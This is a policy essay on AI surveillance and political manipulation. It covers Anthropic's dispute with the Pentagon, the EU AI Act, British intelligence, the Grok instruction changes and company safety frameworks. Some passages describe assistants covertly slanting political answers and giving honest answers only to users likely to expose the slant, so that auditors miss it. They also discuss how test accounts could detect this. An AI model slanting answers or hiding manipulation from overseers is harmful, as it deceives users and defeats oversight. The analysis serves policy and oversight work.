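The main objection to Anthropic's position is that nobody elected the company to add to the limits that legislators and judges place on an elected government. If a company may refuse to help with surveillance, it could later refuse to help enforce competition law. Commanders also have a practical reason to worry about software that might decline a task during an operation, or that its maker could alter.

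The reply is that declining to sell something doesn't overrule anyone. The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor, and voters could still have changed the law in either direction. This argument seems right when a company states its terms openly and the customer has other suppliers. It would be much less convincing if the company were the only supplier or had hidden the restriction. The Pentagon went further than ending the contract, and other companies will notice what refusing cost Anthropic, which says it has lost billions of dollars in business.

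The refusal did little to protect people from surveillance. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks. OpenAI says its agreement bans mass domestic surveillance, but the ban's reach again depends on what that term covers. Anthropic's restriction protected only Americans, and the company could have dropped it at any time. On the republican view of freedom, people whose protection depends on a company's goodwill are still subject to that company's power.

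### What Europe forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation applies to AI that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. In the hospital example, a regulator that proved the assistant deceived the woman about the closure would still have to show that the deception changed her decision and that significant harm was likely to follow. A small slant across millions of conversations could swing a vote without any one conversation meeting that standard. AI designed to influence how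 people vote is legal but counts as high-risk, so it is subject to duties such as documentation and human oversight. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of the high-risk duties until December 2027 and to add a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

The ban on social scoring covers companies as well as governments. It prohibits rating people on their behaviour or personality over time if the score leads to bad treatment that is in an unrelated area or out of proportion to what they did. For example, a city may not refuse someone a nursery place because they argued with their neighbours, though a bank may still turn down a borrower who missed loan payments.

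The EU's AI Act bars police from using live facial recognition in public places except to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes listed in the act. Police need permission from a judge or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours. The rules are looser for recorded footage, such as when police film a demonstration and identify people a week later, but the act still doesn't allow untargeted searches with no link to a crime.

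In 2025, Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended. The penalty was a fine of up to about €500, so the offence was far less serious than the crimes for which the EU's AI Act lets police use real-time facial recognition. Whether the Act prohibited the searches depended partly on how soon after filming police ran them. Budapest's march went ahead in June with a very large crowd.

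The act's widest exception is for AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which is entirely exempt even if a private company operates it. A government that wanted to watch its opponents would therefore have a reason to call them a security threat, and a court would then have to decide whether they really were one.

### Britain's intelligence agencies

Britain, though outside the EU, makes similar exceptions. In November 2026 Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concluded that British intelligence agencies appear to use AI, almost entirely in secret, to map relationships, analyse sentiment, predict people's movements and identify targets. The campaign group thinks this use of AI may be as significant for surveillance as the public's adoption of the unencrypted internet in the 1990s. The full report says that the agencies can be exempt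 from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, which governs their surveillance, has serious gaps in its coverage of AI.

Privacy International's findings about how the agencies use AI are partly inference, because it had to work from leaks, procurement notices, public statements and what other countries do. The findings are weak evidence of any particular practice, but the need to rely on such sources is good evidence that a well-informed outsider can't find out how the agencies use AI.

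The law still places some limits on the agencies. They follow a separate set of data protection rules, according to *Scope and key definitions*, guidance from the ICO, the British data regulator. A minister and a senior judge must both approve a warrant for the most intrusive powers. People who suspect unlawful surveillance can complain to a special tribunal, which ruled in January 2023 that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data for years. But that case depended on failings that MI5 had reported to its regulator itself.

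AI poses a particular problem for the rules on bulk datasets, which mostly contain information about people of no interest to the agencies. The *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) endorsed lighter rules, subject to conditions, for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, and Parliament introduced such rules in 2024. Lighter rules make sense for datasets like a public company register. But a model can combine several harmless datasets into a revealing profile, so judging each one separately may underestimate what the agencies learn.

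### Looking inside a feed or an assistant

The more personal a private company's influence on opinion is, the harder it is to inspect. The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders some insight into how feeds work. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, undergo an independent audit every year, and offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data to study these risks.

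The audits are useful but limited, because the company chooses and pays its auditor, who checks whether it has followed the act, not whether the feed has changed anyone's politics. Data access could do more. The researchers who tested X's algorithm in 2023 had to recruit and pay thousands of users, but with internal records they might have seen what the algorithm promoted to everyone. Companies may resist giving access. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier, enough time for a country to hold a national election before the decision.

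An assistant's private answers are harder to study, and an operator can easily change them. In May 2025, for example, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, and began publishing them.

That July, Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates. The New York Times asked different versions of Grok 41 political questions and found that the July changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left.

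People caught the first change because it was absurd and appeared in public posts on X. They could trace the second because Musk had announced it and xAI had published Grok's instructions. An operator that announced nothing could train a slant into an assistant used in private conversations, and published instructions would not reveal it.

Outsiders could look for such a slant by creating test accounts. If an operator slanted political answers for one account in 1,000 at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test accounts would receive slanted answers is

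1 − 0.999ⁿ.

That chance is 63% with 1,000 accounts and 95% with 3,000, which a university could afford. Researchers would still have to recognise the slant, and the calculation fails if the operator chooses its targets. If an assistant slanted its answers only for undecided voters with a year of private conversations, new test accounts would get unslanted answers. Detecting that would require access to the operator's systems, or many real users willing to share their conversations.

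It is also unclear who should have the power to stop a chatbot's slant. Musk's changes to Grok may well have been legal, and in the United States a company could argue that freedom of speech protects its chatbot's opinions. A regulator that could order an assistant to be neutral would have to define neutrality, and a bad government would want that power. Requiring operators to disclose political instructions and keep records of changes avoids most of this problem, because users and journalists can then judge the slant for themselves.

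### The weakest power in each setting

| System | Who can see it | Who can challenge it | Who can stop it | Weakest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US data purchases | Agencies, and reporters through leaks | Hardly anyone, since buyers don't notify people | Congress | Challenging |
| Section 702 | A secret court and some legislators | Mainly companies and criminal defendants | Congress, after a delay | Seeing |
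| Flock's cameras | Police, and the public through search logs | Drivers who learn of a search | Each city, for its own cameras | Stopping |
| Military use of commercial AI | The Pentagon and, in part, its suppliers | Suppliers, at great cost | Congress, since suppliers are replaceable | Stopping |
| British intelligence agencies | Ministers, judges and official overseers | A special tribunal | Ministers and Parliament | Seeing |
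| Police facial recognition in the EU | Police and the authority that approves it | Courts and regulators, except on national security | Courts and regulators | Challenging, once a state claims national security |
| Large feeds in the EU | Auditors and approved researchers | Users and regulators | The Commission, slowly | Stopping |
| Private assistants | The operator | Users who happen to notice | Mostly the operator | Seeing |

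Greater openness would help most with Section 702, the British agencies and private assistants, because people can't contest what they don't know about. It would help less with Flock's cameras. Their search logs have already embarrassed several police forces, but a city that objects still can't switch off its neighbours' cameras.

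## Should it count as a separate risk?

AI companies and legislators keep lists of the dangers that developers should test for, report or guard against. Several include manipulation, usually with weaker rules than those for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Few mention surveillance, and only one prominent list combines the two. Inclusion matters because a company may hold back a model over a danger it has agreed to track, but usually has no duty to look for others.

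### What OpenAI dropped and partly restored

OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for its models' most dangerous abilities, in December 2023. Persuasion was one of the four categories it tracked, and in 2024 the company rated its o1 model a medium risk in that category. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would stop assessing models before release for their potential to help swing elections or create highly effective propaganda.

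OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks an ability only if the danger meets five criteria. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would instead rely on its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

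OpenAI listed manipulation as a risk again a year later, apparently because of new laws. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with rules in California and the European Union, covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. The last includes election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for each of the other risks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its announcement of the document that the Preparedness Framework, which leaves persuasion out, remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious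 risks.

That foundation may change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It does not appear to have published a new version by early December. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still assesses models in the three categories from 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

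However, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the new October 2026 version of the Model Spec makes human agency one of five core values and tells models to help users make their own decisions. An assistant that followed this would not steer anyone's view of a hospital closure. But OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, and a core value does not set a threshold that a model can fail.

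### Google, Anthropic and the public lists

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and this could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. The new version adds lower thresholds in two other areas, for harm that is significant but less than severe, and does not add one for manipulation.

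Google recommends the same protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that could help with a major cyberattack. It argues against stronger protection because manipulation would do its harm more slowly and society could defend itself. This makes sense for propaganda that everyone can see, but it is less convincing for private conversations with an assistant, because slow harm leaves time for a defence only if somebody notices it.

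Anthropic deals with catastrophic dangers under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The main concerns in its *Risk Report* (2026) are misaligned models, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Surveillance and political manipulation come under its separate usage policy, which limits what customers may do with Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports that an update taking effect in November 2026 clarifies the company's position on deception and surveillance systems. According to Yeniçağ's *Anthropic'ten radikal adım*, the update bans tracking people without their consent, whether live or by analysing old data. It also bans using fake accounts to simulate support, but relaxes a general restriction on personalised voter targeting to allow harmless information and translation.

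The EU's code of practice gives manipulation its strongest official status. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Goldman and Kahn noted that some Members of the European Parliament objected to a draft because it made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final code, from July 2025, requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which it defines as strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. It lists privacy, democratic processes and concentration of power only as wider matters that companies should consider when they look for further risks.

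Two other lists are non-binding surveys of the field. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has sections on manipulation and on human autonomy but none on surveillance. The AI Risk Repository, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines dozens of earlier lists. One of its subcategories is "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which comes closest to the whole concern.

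| List | Manipulation | Surveillance | How it measures harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Left to other policies | Not tracked | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Listed, without tiers | Not listed | Severe harm, including over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Google's framework | Exploratory threshold | No threshold | Severe harm, with no figure |
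| Anthropic's usage policy | Bans some deceptive campaigning | Bans tracking without consent | No threshold, since it restricts uses |
| EU code of practice | Signatories must assess it | Not named, though privacy is | Effects on rights and society |
| California's law | Not covered | Not covered | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion, in one incident |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Has its own section | No section | No threshold |
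| MIT AI Risk Repository | Shares a subcategory with surveillance | Shares a subcategory with manipulation | No threshold |

### Harm without an incident

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An AI model must also contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

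An assistant that slanted its answers for a year and changed the result of a referendum would injure nobody and damage no property. A system that contributed to one death a week in unrelated cases would contribute to 52 deaths in a year without coming near the threshold. The mass detentions in Xinjiang would also be hard to bring under the law, because detention counts as neither an injury nor a loss of property. In addition, the law covers only frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose systems, and the platform that flagged people in Xinjiang was too crude to be one.

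Legislators have good reasons for choosing such thresholds, since companies need to know when to report something and courts can count deaths more easily than they can measure damage to public debate. A law could still add up harm over a year instead of per incident, or count people whom officials detain or refuse benefits because of an AI system's mistake. A law can also do without casualty figures. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's effects on fundamental rights and society as a whole, but two honest assessors could reach different conclusions about the same model under such a definition.

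OpenAI's requirement that a harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" creates a similar problem. Slow political harm is not instantaneous, so it qualifies only if nobody can repair it. Manipulation that helped make a dictatorship permanent would qualify, but the effect of a single conversation would not, because most of it fades within months. Whether persuasion belongs in the Preparedness Framework therefore depends partly on how seriously OpenAI takes the argument about permanent tyranny.

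Surveillance meets some of OpenAI's criteria more easily than persuasion does. It is measurable, because researchers can test how often a model identifies an anonymous author, and it is new, because nobody could read a whole country's messages for $13,000 a day in 2021. The obstacle is severity, which is judged by deaths and economic damage, so a million people being afraid to speak would not count.

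### Is it really a different risk?

A separate category is useful if the danger arises in its own way, has measurable warning signs, and has remedies specific to it. Being missing from most lists is not enough reason to add it. Surveillance, manipulation and the combination of the two meet these three criteria to different degrees.

Surveillance on its own passes all of them. It harms people by identifying them and giving others the power to punish them, which can happen without changing anyone's opinion. Its warning signs include police purchases of facial recognition and the number of searches for citizens' names. Its remedies include warrants, deletion rules and limits on selling data. Surveillance is therefore a distinct danger, but legislators recognised it long before AI and could deal with much of what AI adds by updating existing laws.

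Manipulation can also work without surveillance, since it can change a person's vote without any data about them. It has remedies too, such as requiring companies to disclose the political instructions they give their AI assistants. Its warning signs are weaker. Experiments can measure how far a model changes opinions, but this doesn't separate manipulation from other persuasion. On public policy, Google DeepMind found no significant difference between a model told to manipulate and one told not to deceive. A threshold based on opinion change would therefore flag good teaching as well as manipulation.

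A better test might compare people who know a model's goal with people who don't. If the model moved opinions by 4 points in the first group and 10 in the second, 6 points would depend on concealment. Two equally persuasive models could score very differently. A company could run this test before releasing a model, although the result would apply only to volunteers in an experiment.

### When the parts work together

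Surveillance and opinion manipulation should count as a separate risk only if combining them does more than add one harm to the other. Experiments have found that personal data makes messages only slightly more persuasive, though this is the effect people usually cite. Two other mechanisms seem more important.

The first is that surveillance and control of a feed can close different routes to the same protest. Suppose residents can hear about a march from an organiser or from their feed, and each route independently reaches 60% of them. Together, the two routes reach

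1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%.

If police use surveillance to find and silence the organisers, 60% of residents still hear about the march from their feeds. If the feed hides the march but the organisers are free to talk, 60% still hear about it. Each measure alone cuts the audience by 24 percentage points, from 84% to 60%. Together they cut it to zero, a loss of 84 points, whereas the separate losses add up to 48.

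The example assumes that each measure closes its route completely, which no real government is likely to manage. Evidence on the size of the effect is also missing. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese cities under the same national censorship, so their results can't show how much less facial recognition would have achieved without that censorship.

Surveillance can also help hide manipulation, because an operator can use what it knows about its users to give honest answers to anyone likely to expose it. This helps the operator even if surveillance doesn't make its messages more persuasive. Neither surveillance nor manipulation would have this effect alone, which is the best reason to think the combination has its own causal route.

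The warning signs would come mainly from how organisations use a model rather than from the model itself. An auditor could check whether the part of an assistant that answers political questions can read a user's profile, whether data from a clinic reaches a feed, and how many people would lose essential services if they stopped using the system. Nobody yet combines these checks into a standard measure.

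One remedy aimed at the combination is an EU regulation that, since October 2025, has required explicit consent before anyone uses personal data to target online political advertising. It also bans targeting based on profiles that use sensitive data such as political opinions. The regulation restricts only some ways of connecting data collection to political advertising, and bans neither. Because it covers advertisements, an assistant's ordinary answers would normally fall outside it. Extending these restrictions to assistants would address the hospital example more directly than a general privacy law or a general ban on manipulation.

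### The argument over a new category

Supporters of a separate category can point to gaps between existing rules. A privacy regulator may find that the woman agreed to let the assistant keep her records, an election authority may find no advertisement, and an AI regulator may find that the underlying model passed its tests. All three could be right even though nobody had examined how the whole system affected her.

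Company frameworks also have a gap in the kinds of actors they cover. OpenAI plans its safeguards mainly around malicious users and misaligned models. Google defines misuse as the work of "threat actors" and relies on measures such as background checks and access restrictions for its own staff. Neither approach deals well with a company that slants its own assistant or a police force that uses a model lawfully, which are two of the main ways the concern could come true.

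The strongest objection is that the proposed category is vague. An unnamed AI safety researcher told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is harder to define, less clearly harmful and harder to test for before release than the danger of someone building a weapon. Persuasion can also help people question conspiracy theories. Adding surveillance, dependence and failed oversight would make the category vaguer still, and almost any popular app would show some sign of it.

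The lists include other vaguely defined dangers, though. OpenAI also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, but it still wrote three of them. The difficulty of testing is a better objection, because an operator can add a slant long after release, when no laboratory is watching. This supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring how people use its models. Such monitoring can catch a customer who runs fake accounts, but people who worry about the company itself would need someone else to inspect the system.

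Another objection is that existing work already covers the danger. Privacy law deals with the data, usage policies deal with propaganda, and research on concentrated power deals with coups. On this view, legislators should fix the weak points in each, and a new category would only divide responsibility further. Much of this is right. For example, stopping police from buying location data requires a law on those purchases, however the risk is classified.

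But the three existing fields don't cover everything. If officials gradually hand decisions to software until no human is effectively in charge, it's possible that power hasn't concentrated and no customer has broken a usage policy. MIT's combined subcategory has the same limitation, because it describes people who use AI to manipulate politics. A system that gradually began steering people without instructions would belong elsewhere in the database, under the loss of human agency.

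Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI ignored context when it downgraded persuasion, because persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them. Her concern has since become more pressing, because AI has out-argued champion debaters in experiments.

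On balance, the combination should have its own entry in assessments of how governments and companies use AI, even when each part is legal. The case for a single threshold that every new model must pass is much weaker, because no test of a model can show who will run it, what data they will connect to it or whether a court can stop them. A test for manipulation alone would still be worthwhile if it measured deception instead of persuasiveness.

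### What a listing changes

Under OpenAI's rules, a model with a High rating in a tracked category needs safeguards before release. A Critical rating requires them even during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

The company's Astra model is one example. According to Axios, when OpenAI judged in August 2026 that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. Much other work stopped until it could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating in September and said it required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

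OpenAI has set no level of persuasiveness that would trigger similar steps. Even if a new model changed twice as many minds as the last one, OpenAI's published thresholds would not require a delay. Google does set a threshold for manipulation. When a model reaches it, Google has to produce a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public.

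Google itself judges that argument, and it can consider what rival models already do. If a competitor offers an equally manipulative model with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own would add little risk. This reasoning is reasonable for a recipe that anyone can already find, but it works badly for influence that builds up across many conversations. Ten companies could each conclude that their own assistant made little difference, even though together they reached most of the population.

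The risks that companies list can also influence the law. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for AI rules in California, New York and the EU. Those frameworks began with dangers that a laboratory could test for in a model. For example, the first version of Anthropic's committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Surveillance never fitted this pattern well, because its danger comes mostly from the data and the authority of whoever uses it.

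A company's list also can't bind a government that runs a freely available model on its own computers, so in that case the obligation has to fall on the organisation using the system. Once the AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems apply, public bodies will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use many of those systems. If a city adopted the assistant in the hospital example and its assessment treated the combination as a risk, staff would have to check whether complaints about the closure could affect what residents saw in their feeds, and whether someone who gave up the assistant could still see a doctor.
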